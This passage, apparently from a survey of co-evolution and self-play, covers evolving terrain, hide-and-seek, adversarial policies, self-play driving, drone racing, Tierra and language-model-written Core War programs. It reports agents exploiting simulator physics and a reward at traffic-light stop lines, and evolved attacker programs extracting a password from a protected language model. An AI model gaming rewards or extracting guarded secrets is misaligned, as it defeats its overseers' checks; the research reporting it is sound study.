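The walkers in both versions of POET had fixed bodies, which limited the gaps they could jump. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) let the legs evolve too in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*. Eight numbers set the width and height of the four leg segments, each within 75% of its original size. A population of 192 walkers with different legs and controllers evolved on each course, instead of POET's single controller.

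They wanted to know whether changing terrain would keep evolution from settling too early on bodies that suit their current controllers. They ran POET and two alternatives ten times each. One alternative kept the ground flat throughout. The other used a hand-made rotation of five courses, which switched every five generations and became harder as the walkers improved.

POET's populations had significantly more varied bodies than either alternative, even though Stensby and colleagues measured this only on POET's flat course. Transfers may explain this, because they can bring in a population that evolved on different terrain. However, all three methods had 384,000 evaluations per run, and POET had to divide them among several populations. Each population therefore had less time to settle on one design, which may account for some of the extra variety.

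Walkers from the hand-made rotation coped well with many new courses, whereas POET's walkers coped only with courses fairly similar to those they had already seen. If the aim is one robust robot, switching often between a few well-chosen courses may work better than evolving the terrain.

Harder terrain may also improve bodies indirectly. In their 2025 survey of designing bodies and controllers together, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that agents evolved on progressively harder terrain developed bodies that made later learning more efficient.

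### Language models that design terrain and tasks

In all these systems, new terrain comes from random mutation or from an adversary that learns by trial and error. *LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) used a language model instead. The robots were simulated soft robots made of small blocks, and only their controllers and the terrain evolved. The researchers drew a set of terrains by hand, wrote a caption for each, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce terrain from a caption. The model could then generate terrain from requests such as "difficult environment with mountains". It also produced recognisable terrain for words missing from its training captions, such as "spiky".

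To mutate a terrain, the program had a 50% chance of sending the model the same description again, which gave a different result each time. Otherwise, it sent a description that a language model had altered. Aki and colleagues included the altered descriptions because earlier research suggested that language models can recognise interesting variations. The terrains that the robots encountered therefore depended on the variations the language model produced as well as the captions that Aki and colleagues had written.

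Aki and colleagues compared LLM-POET with Enhanced POET, which produced 95 terrains to LLM-POET's 97. For each terrain, they trained a robot on that terrain alone five times and subtracted the best score from the co-evolved robot's score. The average difference was 1.11 ± 0.42 for LLM-POET and 0.83 ± 0.42 for Enhanced POET. They describe this as a 34% larger gain from co-evolution, but the gap between the averages is smaller than the uncertainty in either one. The difference could also be larger because LLM-POET's terrains were harder to learn in isolation, rather than because its robots had learned more. The experiment shows that a language model can generate the terrain, but it is weak evidence that the resulting robots are better.

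By 2026, language models were also the agents, in environments made up of tasks such as repairing software or finding information. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main ways these environments change. One is "difficulty-driven" evolution, in which tasks become harder as the agent improves.

The mathematics of training explains why difficulty has to keep pace. In GRPO, a common method for training language-model agents, the model attempts the same task several times. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, the attempts have a mean reward *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the method assigns the attempt this value:

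*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) / (*σ* + *δ*)

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive value more likely and those in attempts with a negative value less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Successes out of 8 | Value of each success | Value of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
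| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A task has no training value if the model always fails it or always solves it. The first case is the bootstrap problem again. For much the same reason, POET uses lower and upper score limits to exclude courses that are too hard or too easy.

Zong and colleagues describe several systems that adapt tasks in this way. In some, from 2025 and 2026, a task generator adjusts the difficulty to the agent's success rate. In SEAD (2026), a customer service agent practises on simulated customers, who become harder to handle as the agent improves. Socratic-SWE (2026) creates new software repair tasks from records of how the agent solved earlier ones. The agent's successes and failures determine which tasks these systems generate, much as the walkers' scores determine which courses survive in POET.

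Unlike POET's walkers, some of these agents also face scoring rules that change. Wang and colleagues scored every walker with the same formula on every course, so a score of 230 always meant the same thing. Some of the systems in Zong and colleagues' survey generate a new checking program for each task. RLAnything (2026) updates the agent, the tasks and the reward together, in computer use, games and coding. Changing the scoring rules extends the method to tasks that no single formula could score, but it also removes the safeguard of a fixed formula. If a generated checker accepts a wrong answer, an agent can succeed by exploiting the error, and a generator that relies only on success rates may then treat the flawed task as suitably difficult.

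## Hide-and-seek, wrestling and driving learned through self-play

PAIRED trains its agents by reinforcement learning on levels that another network designs. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the challenge grows without a designer. Self-play closely resembles competitive co-evolution, and its scores are just as hard to interpret because of the Red Queen effect.

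### Gradients instead of selection

Evolution changes a controller's connections at random and keeps the changes that help, whereas reinforcement learning estimates which changes should help. Typically, one network gives each possible action a probability, and a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow the current situation. Suppose a simulated wrestler ducks 20% of the time when its opponent charges. The critic predicts a 50% chance of winning from that position, but the wrestler wins 70% of the matches in which it ducks. So training shifts every connection slightly in the direction that makes ducking more likely, and the list of those directions is called the gradient.

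Selection of the Khepera predators used only a single number from each match. Gradient training can use every action in a match, which makes much larger networks practical. The Khepera predator had 32 adjustable parameters, while the hide-and-seek agents described below had 1.6 million.

The drawback is a loss of variety. A population of 100 robots can hold several strategies at once, but self-play often has only one network, or one for each side. When that network changes its strategy, the old strategy is lost unless the experimenter saved a copy. Many self-play systems therefore keep an archive of past versions, like a hall of fame. *KlaskTron* (2026) applies self-play to a physical two-player table game. Training only against the best past opponent was unstable because the opponents were too alike, but drawing opponents from the whole pool of past versions worked.

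In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used self-play to train simulated bodies to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past each other. The agents learned to block, duck, tackle and fool their opponents, although the arenas were simple.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues added objects that the agents could use. In their simulated game at OpenAI, one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab an object and lock it in place, and only the team that locked it could unlock it.

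A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, each hider gained a point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area. They gained nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

All the agents used the same network, each with its own observations and memory. The strategies appeared in this order:

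| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the fort | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
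| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building the fort | Later still |

Unlike the Khepera robots, which kept returning to old strategies, the hiders kept their earlier defences and added new ones. At stage 6 they still locked the ramps and built a fort. They may have kept these defences because each remained useful. A hider that stopped locking ramps would probably have lost to seekers that could still use them.

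The sequence depended on a varied arena. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had a single player and the number and shape of boxes were fixed. Without walls, four stages appeared with the full range of teams and boxes, and only two with one-player teams. Progress also depended on the amount of data per update. The standard version reached stage 4 in 34 hours, but versions that used a quarter as much data or less never did.

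Scores did not reliably reflect these changes. The hiders' score kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

The researchers also retrained the agents on five other tasks to see whether they had learned anything of wider use. On three of the five, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than untrained networks and agents trained to explore. On the two building tasks, agents from stage 1, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages. In a test of counting hidden boxes, stage 1 agents did very well, but later agents had lost the ability. The agents' progress through the stages of the game did not give them a general skill with objects.

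### Behaviour that nobody had planned

Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last. Seekers could ride a box, which the team called "box surfing", because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker that stood on a box and held it could therefore move itself and the box together.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed other surprises from the project. Some hiders used a flaw in the simulated contact between objects to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

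The agents also found surprising strategies that did not depend on faulty physics. In a variant of the game, two seekers tried to collect 50 pieces of food while three hiders protected it. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

The experimenters had penalised hiders that came too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When they removed the penalty, the trap evolved in half the training time, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When they applied it throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. This took twice as much training. The seekers ended up trapped in every version of the game. Making the waiting seekers impossible to push would have tackled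 the cause more directly.

Rewards could change the hiders' behavior when the added task was modest. In another variant, hiders earned points for eating food, but only while they were hidden. The food reappeared at random places in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort large enough to enclose it. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

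### Winning by lying on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how robust self-play agents were, using the fighters and footballers that Bansal and colleagues had trained. Those agents had practised against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one of them, the "victim", and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network, and it trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

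In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a "blind" runner, whose network always received a typical starting position for the blocker instead of its actual position.

| Runner | Losses to a normal blocker | Losses to the new blocker |
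|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 86% |
| Blind | 78% | 1% |

A runner that could not see its opponent did worse against a normal blocker but almost never lost to the new one. The new blocker therefore won through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. The new blocker had learned particular positions that disrupted the runner's network.

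The attack was weaker in other games. In sumo between humanoids, a player that fell over lost at once, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than normal opponents won. Attacks on four-legged sumo wrestlers worked poorly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker with fewer joints has fewer ways to produce a confusing posture.

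Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the new blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play well against the normal blocker. Retraining against both blockers worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of its matches, compared with 48% before retraining. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the resulting blockers beat them at least as often as the first new blocker had beaten the original runner. These blockers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so retraining at least seemed to protect it from being confused at a distance.

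The original runner had practised against past versions of its opponents, which encourages historical progress, and Gleave and colleagues note that the agents they attacked could beat a range of opponents, but neither fact guaranteed global progress. The cross-tests that Nolfi and Pagliuca later used would probably have missed this weakness too, because opponents from other self-play runs also stand up and fight. An average over such opponents estimates how an agent will do in ordinary matches. Training an attacker against a frozen agent gives evidence about the agent's worst case, but it shows only that the agent can do at least this badly, because a better attacker might exist.

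Nolfi and Floreano also tested their robots in 1998 by freezing a champion and training newcomers against it, and the newcomers usually won. But a predator that catches a champion prey has at least learned to hunt it, while the blocker on the ground had learned almost nothing about blocking.

### A billion kilometres of simulated traffic

In all of these contests, one side's gain was the other's loss, but in traffic a collision can hurt both drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple used self-play to train simulated drivers without recordings of human driving.

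The Gigaflow simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. One network with three million adjustable numbers controlled every road user, from pedestrians to lorries, and a second network of the same size, called the critic, helped train it. A full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, this would cost less than $8,000. Most driving is uneventful, so the program discarded about 80% of the data and kept the moments when an action was clearly better or worse than the critic had predicted.

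The drivers started at random places and had to reach random destinations. The table shows the main parts of their reward. At the start of each trial, every driver received its own random weights *w*.

| Event | Reward | Range of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | – |
| Collision | −(*w* + 0.1 × own speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −*w* | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −*w* | 0 to 1 |
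| Exceeding a comfort limit on acceleration or jerk | −*w* | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller terms covered lane position, direction, reversing, speed and time. A cautious driver with a collision weight of 3 loses 4.5 points if it crashes at 15 m/s. A reckless one with a weight of 0 still loses 1.5, more than it gains by reaching a destination.

Each driver received its own weights as an input but could not see other drivers' weights or destinations. The same network therefore learned a range of driving styles, and an experimenter could choose one by setting the weights, without retraining. It also had to cope with other drivers whose intentions were hidden, including a few that drove against the traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

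### Why the drivers give way

The drivers learned to merge in turn, yield to oncoming cars and resolve traffic jams, even though the reward had no term for politeness. This is probably because a driver that forces its way through risks a collision and cannot count on the others to make room, while waiting reduces its reward much less. The small time penalty even stopped while a car was stationary, to encourage patience.

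This is caution rather than altruism, because this kind of training credits each action only with the reward of the driver that took it. A driver that lets another through gains nothing from the other's earlier arrival. Considerate driving should therefore appear where it also protects the driver or keeps traffic moving, and may be missing elsewhere. The drivers all share a network, but they differ from the clones in the Lausanne experiments, which evolved to help each other because selection among clones rewards a genome for whatever benefits its copies.

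The weights alone could not guarantee that drivers would obey traffic lights. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, in this case by 0.1% per 0.3-second step. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of all future rewards by about 3%, but waiting five minutes would reduce it by about 63%, enough to make running a red light worthwhile for many drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. The drivers still waited at the much longer red lights they sometimes met in later tests.

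### Tests outside the training world

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the trained network on three driving benchmarks built by other groups, without training it further. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | Self-play driver |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (the "Longest6" routes) | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

The earlier systems were each built or trained for one benchmark. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one from distance, collisions and leaving the road. The self-play driver collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and its fault.

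No human reacted to the self-play car in the tests described as driving among humans. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, but simple rules then controlled the other cars. On a separate test of how closely simulated traffic matches human behaviour, the network scored 0.62, below the 0.66 scored by the best systems trained on human data.

In the Gigaflow simulator, cars averaged 3 million km between incidents with all the weights set for safety. The same network drove every car, so it met only drivers like itself. Human drivers in the United States average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, but they have to deal with bad weather, imperfect vision and other human drivers.

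Later work supports this caution. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers with fixed rewards for 100 billion steps, and they still collided at different rates among self-play cars than among cars that followed simple rules. It credits Gigaflow's random weights with overcoming this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas for a planned test in Tartu, Estonia, but its drivers did worse than Gigaflow's on the outside benchmarks. They negotiated intersections without collisions but ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

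Self-play drivers may also follow conventions that people do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the drivers for behaving like a model trained on human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) needed 30 minutes of recorded human driving to keep self-play drivers compatible with people.

### Racing drones

The strongest results on physical robots come from drone racing. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a network in simulation and ran it without further training on 220-gram drones (*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The drones raced three laps of a 75-metre indoor course at up to 22 m/s, against each other and against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table shows how much of the race each side completed on average before crashing.

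| Race | Drones | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13 trials) | 100% (10 trials) |
| One drone against the champion | 100% (5 trials) | 53% (5 trials) |
| Three drones against the champion | 92% (12 trials) | 58% (4 trials) |

The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race, though he raced them only nine times. Alone and with a flying start, he was about as fast as they were, but in races he usually fell behind early, took more risks to catch up and crashed. The two sides also had different information. Schaepper flew by onboard video, while the drones' controller received every competitor's position from 42 motion-capture cameras.

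The learner trained against its own past versions 75% of the time and against a fixed "league" of 20 other controllers the rest of the time. Four of the 20 had learned to fly fast alone and ignored other drones. The other 16 were versions of four controllers that had trained together, saved at various stages.

Geles and colleagues compared the training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Controllers trained alone had the fastest laps, at 4.93 seconds, but failed to complete most races. The league-trained controllers averaged 4.96 seconds and completed the largest share of their races. Part of this advantage came from seeing the other drones, which the controllers trained alone could not do. Controllers trained through self-play against only their past versions, with the same view of opponents, completed about 80% of their races, so the varied league seems to have helped as well.

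Racing a controller against the partners it trained with is a poor test. Controllers that had trained together settled on separate racing lines and almost never collided with each other, but when each raced against copies of itself, the completion rate dropped to about 60%. League-trained controllers reached about 90% in the same test, though their rate fell to 56% with eight drones, twice as many as in training.

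Geles and colleagues suggest that self-play can produce safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". Their reward did, however, include penalties for collisions and for flying within 20 cm of another drone. If *v* is the drone's speed in metres per second and *d* is the distance to the nearest drone in metres, the proximity penalty per step is:

(0.01*v* + 1) × exp(−7(*d* − 0.1)/0.1)

At 20 m/s, a drone earns about 0.4 points per step for progress towards the next gate. The penalty for being near a rival is only about 0.04 at a distance of 15 cm, but it rises to 1.2 at 10 cm, where the drones touch. The first coefficient, 0.01, also scales part of the collision penalty. Raising it made the drones slower and safer, while lowering it made them faster and more likely to crash.

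The best training setting depends on what counts as success. The controllers trained alone won the largest share of the simulated races despite their crashes, so an owner who cared only about winning might prefer them.

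## Competing programs evolved by language models

Although they are not robots, computer programs that fight each other are an extreme case of co-evolution, because their environment consists almost entirely of rival programs. A Khepera predator, by contrast, had to deal with walls, sensor noise and slow wheels whatever the prey did. In the most recent experiments, language models write the programs and keep rewriting them as the opponents change.

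### Core War

The best-known contest of this kind is Core War, a game from 1984. Players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a simple language close to machine code, and load them into a shared block of memory called the core. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can split into several processes, each running from its own place in the core. A process dies when it reaches an invalid instruction, and a warrior loses when all its processes are dead. Warriors therefore attack by writing invalid instructions into addresses where the opponent's code might be.

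The core does not distinguish code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent or itself. The simplest warrior is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address. The simulator then runs the copy, which copies itself again, so the warrior moves through memory. Human players have also written warriors that overwrite addresses at random, fill the core with copies of themselves, or scan it for the opponent before attacking.

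### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that Core War programs could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Instructions in Redcode, the language of Core War, contain numbers, so even a version with ten operations has about 10<sup>11</sup> possible instructions. Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra with only 32 instructions and no numbers inside them. To jump to another place in memory, a Tierra program gives a short pattern such as 0010, and the computer searches for the nearest complementary pattern, 1101.

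Ray wrote one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The computer gave every program a slice of processor time in turn and occasionally flipped a bit. Once the memory was about 80% full, the computer began deleting programs, mostly those that were old or had caused many errors. Programs could run each other's code but not overwrite it. Ray set no goal or fitness formula, so a program's fitness was the number of copies it left.

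A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. The pattern 1100 marked the ancestor's copying routine, and 1110 marked the end of the program. When a mutation changed 1100 to 1110, the program measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those. The offspring had no copying routine, but when it called one, the computer could find the routine's pattern in a neighbouring program and run that program's routine. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and several other kinds of program followed.

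| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Used its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Used its own routine, while the 45-instruction parasites around it died out |
| New parasite | 51 | Survived alongside the resistant host |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Used its own routine and the processor time of parasites |
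| Social program | 61 | Reproduced only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Captured control as it passed between social programs |

When a parasite called a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyperparasite's. The parasite never got control back, and its processor copied the hyperparasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Ray thought this relatedness then allowed the social programs to evolve, which fits the Lausanne experiments on altruism, but he did not vary relatedness to test this. The social programs also had the advantage of being shorter.

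With mutation switched off, the hosts and parasites kept the same strategies, but their numbers rose and fell in turn. Parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, then died off because few of them could find a copying routine within reach, and the hosts recovered. The Khepera populations, by contrast, stayed the same size and changed strategy. Parasites also preserved variety. When Ray started with hosts of 20 different sizes, only eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions. In a similar run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite's.

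Nobody had programmed these relationships, but they depended on how Ray divided processor time among the programs. Equal shares of time favoured short programs, and many small parasites evolved. When he gave longer programs more time, the programs grew, reaching more than 23,000 instructions in one run.

### A language model in place of random mutation

Ray changed the language so that programs could survive random mutations. In *Digital Red Queen* (January 2026), Kumar and colleagues at Sakana AI and MIT instead kept Redcode and replaced random mutation with a language model. Other researchers had already evolved Core War warriors with ordinary evolutionary algorithms, so Ray had been too pessimistic. But a language model can rewrite a whole program in one step and still produce something that runs.

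A run consists of rounds, and each round works like this:

1. The language model receives a description of Redcode and writes new warriors, many of them altered versions of existing ones.
2. The simulator plays each new warrior against champions from earlier rounds and calculates its fitness.
3. An archive keeps the warrior if it is the best of its kind so far.
4. After many repetitions, the best warrior in the archive becomes the champion of the round. It never changes again, and it joins the opponents for the next round.

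The archive uses a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the core they use. A new warrior competes only with the current occupant of its own cell. A warrior with a thousand processes therefore cannot displace a much weaker one with a single process, and the model can go on improving both. When the researchers merged all the cells into one, so that only the best warrior survived, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

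Fitness depends on staying alive and on eliminating others. In a battle of *N* warriors over *T* time steps, the surviving warriors share *N*/*T* points at every step. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and the first kills the second at step 20,000. Each has earned 0.25 points by then, and the winner earns another 1.5 over the remaining steps, so the final scores are 1.75 and 0.25. If both survive, each scores 1. The total is 2 in either case, as in Sims's contest.

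### Specialists that beat one opponent

Before running an arms race, the researchers evolved a warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors, using a single round of 1,000 steps for each. The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. Without evolution, a warrior it wrote defeated only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. Choosing the best of eight attempts produced a set of warriors that together defeated 22.1%.

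The 294 evolved warriors did far better as a set than individually. Of the human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But a single evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors on average, because most had learned to beat little besides the one opponent they trained against. The set's higher success rate would be useful only to a player who knew the opponent in advance and could pick the right warrior.

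### Ninety-six arms races

To see whether changing opponents would produce generalists, the researchers started a run of many rounds from each of 96 varied human-written warriors. They varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. They then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution, and defined a warrior's generality as the share it defeated or tied. Like the cross-tests that Nolfi and Pagliuca used, this measure estimates global progress.

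Average generality rose over the rounds, whatever the number of past opponents. One of the strongest warriors, which the language model named Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, defeated 80% of the human warriors and tied with another 4%. The researchers picked it as an example, so it isn't typical.

The rise is surprising for the runs in which each champion faced only its immediate predecessor, because that arrangement is the most likely to cause cycling. It may have happened because, unlike in the Khepera experiments, every round began with all earlier champions in the starting archive, so old strategies remained available even when the old opponents did not count towards fitness.

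Evolving programs against ten past opponents instead of one cut the number of cycles by 77%. A cycle here is a group of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Unlike the cycling of the predator and prey robots, many of these cycles can occur in a run without any return to an old strategy.

### Similar behaviour from different code

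The runs started from different warriors and never exchanged programs, yet their champions slowly became more alike in behaviour. The researchers described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the 317 human warriors. Across the 96 runs, these lists varied less in later rounds than in early ones. Within each run, the champion's list also changed less from round to round as the run went on. The method partly explains this second result, because each new champion changes the set of opponents less as the set grows.

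The champions' source code varied as much across runs in late rounds as in early ones, as measured with an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. The researchers compare this with birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

The convergence is weak. It appears only in the average over many runs, and individual runs may not follow it. The fitted curve is also logarithmic, so each equal step towards similarity takes longer than the last. If the variation fell by a tenth between round 1 and round 10, the next fall of that size would take until round 100, and the one after that until round 1,000.

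Some of the convergence may also be a by-product of getting better. Two warriors that each defeat half of the test opponents might have no victories in common, but two that each defeat 90% must share victories over at least 80% of the opponents, even if they fight in quite different ways, which the scores barely reflect. All the runs also used the same language model, which could push them in the same direction, although one might then expect the code to converge as well. *DEI*, from May 2026, extends the method to several language models that share their champions after each round, which should make it easier to separate the influence of the model from that of the game.

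The findings offer limited help in predicting the result of an arms race. An experimenter could reasonably expect later champions to be more general than early ones, and to have somewhat more similar strengths and weaknesses. The outcome of a particular run remains uncertain, and the code it will produce is even harder to predict. Identical rules can also lead to lasting differences, as they did in the signalling robots that Wischmann and colleagues evolved.

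The researchers also tried to predict a warrior's generality from its source code alone. A simple linear formula applied to the embeddings accounted for 44% to 46% of the variation in generality between warriors. Measuring generality directly takes 317 match-ups of up to 80,000 steps each, so even a rough prediction could save time by helping researchers discard poor candidates early. It would be a poor substitute for the matches, since it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

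*Digital Red Queen* is simpler than most of the robot experiments because only one side evolves at a time, against champions that no longer change. As a next step, Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve at once, which would be closer to what happened in Tierra.

### Pursuit and evasion written as code

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had earlier used a language model to evolve both sides of a chase. Their game, Car Tag, comes from a 1951 mathematical problem. On an endless plane, a pursuer moves two-thirds faster than an evader but can turn only gradually, while the evader can change direction instantly. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader. Both sides are scored by the time until the catch, as in the time-scored Khepera experiments. Each pairing played 100 games from random starting positions.

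The language model, GPT-4o, wrote each player as a complete program. The first pursuer steered towards the evader's current position, and the first evader turned in a random direction every 20 steps. Dharna and colleagues then compared three forms of self-play with a baseline in which the model received no results. Each method produced 250 programs per side.

| Method | What the model had to write | Which programs survived |
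|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A better program, given the latest score | The current one on each side |
| Novelty search | A program unlike the examples shown | All that were new enough |
| Quality-diversity | A program unlike the examples shown | New ones, and otherwise the better of two similar ones |
| Open-loop baseline | Another program, with no scores | The current one on each side |

The quality-diversity method resembles the MAP-Elites archive in *Digital Red Queen*, but it doesn't rely on hand-chosen grid axes. An embedding model finds the existing programs most similar to a new one, and the language model decides whether the new program is really different.

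The programs used a much wider range of techniques than a small neural network could. Some pursuers searched through possible future moves, and one ran a small evolutionary algorithm to choose each turn. The best evaders were simpler, and many just estimated where the pursuer was heading and moved away. To compare the methods of evolving programs, Dharna and colleagues entered the best pursuer and evader from each in a tournament with human-designed players. Only the quality-diversity method produced both a strong pursuer and a strong evader. Its pursuer was at least as good as the human-designed ones, and its evader matched the best human-designed evader. However, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

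The open-loop baseline also produced pursuers that beat human-designed ones. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already knew how to control a pursuer from textbooks and published code. If so, competition contributed little to the quality of these players. Asking for novelty had a clearer effect. The two methods that did so produced more variety, covering significantly more of a map of possible programs than the other two did, on both sides of the game.

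The language model made a large difference. Dharna and colleagues tried to evolve the same programs with random edits to the text, and none of the resulting programs ran, much as Ray would have predicted. With mutations designed by hand for this game, about half of the programs ran, but after 100,000 steps they filled only four of the map's 625 cells for pursuers and two for evaders.

A second game tested the methods on a problem whose solutions the model was less likely to know. Attacking programs had to get a secret password out of another language model, which had seven levels of protection. All three forms of self-play produced attackers that passed the first six levels, while the open-loop baseline rarely passed levels 3 and 4 and never passed levels 5 and 6, so feedback was essential. No method passed level 7. New defending programs, even the open-loop ones, then stopped a set of 18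 strong attackers within ten steps. The attackers had evolved against fixed defences and had no chance to respond to the new ones, so the game showed one exchange of attack and defence rather than a sustained arms race.

### Testing champions and mixing them

Later work has used larger programs and new ways of using past champions. In *CodeClash* (2025), language models write programs that compete in six games, including Core War, poker and tank duels. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a maritime capture-the-flag game with three players per team. They turned to this method after neural networks they had trained by reinforcement learning failed to beat hand-written strategies.

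FAMOU starts from four handwritten strategies and adds each new champion to the pool of opponents. When progress stalls, it doubles the weight of the opponent the champion does worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, for example, that opponent would go from 20% of the score to 40%, and the others would fall to 15% each. FAMOU also retests promising programs in 20 games per opponent before one becomes champion. The extra games matter because scores from three games had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games.

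Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two systems that do not add champions to the pool. The table shows the share of games won with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, averaged over three runs.

| System | Against training opponents | Against unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

The three systems did about equally well against familiar opponents, but only FAMOU kept most of its advantage against unfamiliar ones. A FAMOU program also came first in the hardware round-robin of a 2026 competition and third in simulation.

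It is less certain that adding champions caused the difference. Removing that feature lowered FAMOU's combined score, which rewards both wins and winning margins, from 0.521 to 0.450. Removing the 20-game check lowered it further, to 0.385. Yet removing all three special features at once gave 0.432, better than removing the check alone. Each test was run only once, and scores varied widely between runs. FAMOU also used more computation than the other methods, because Li and colleagues gave each method the same number of steps but not the same number of games.

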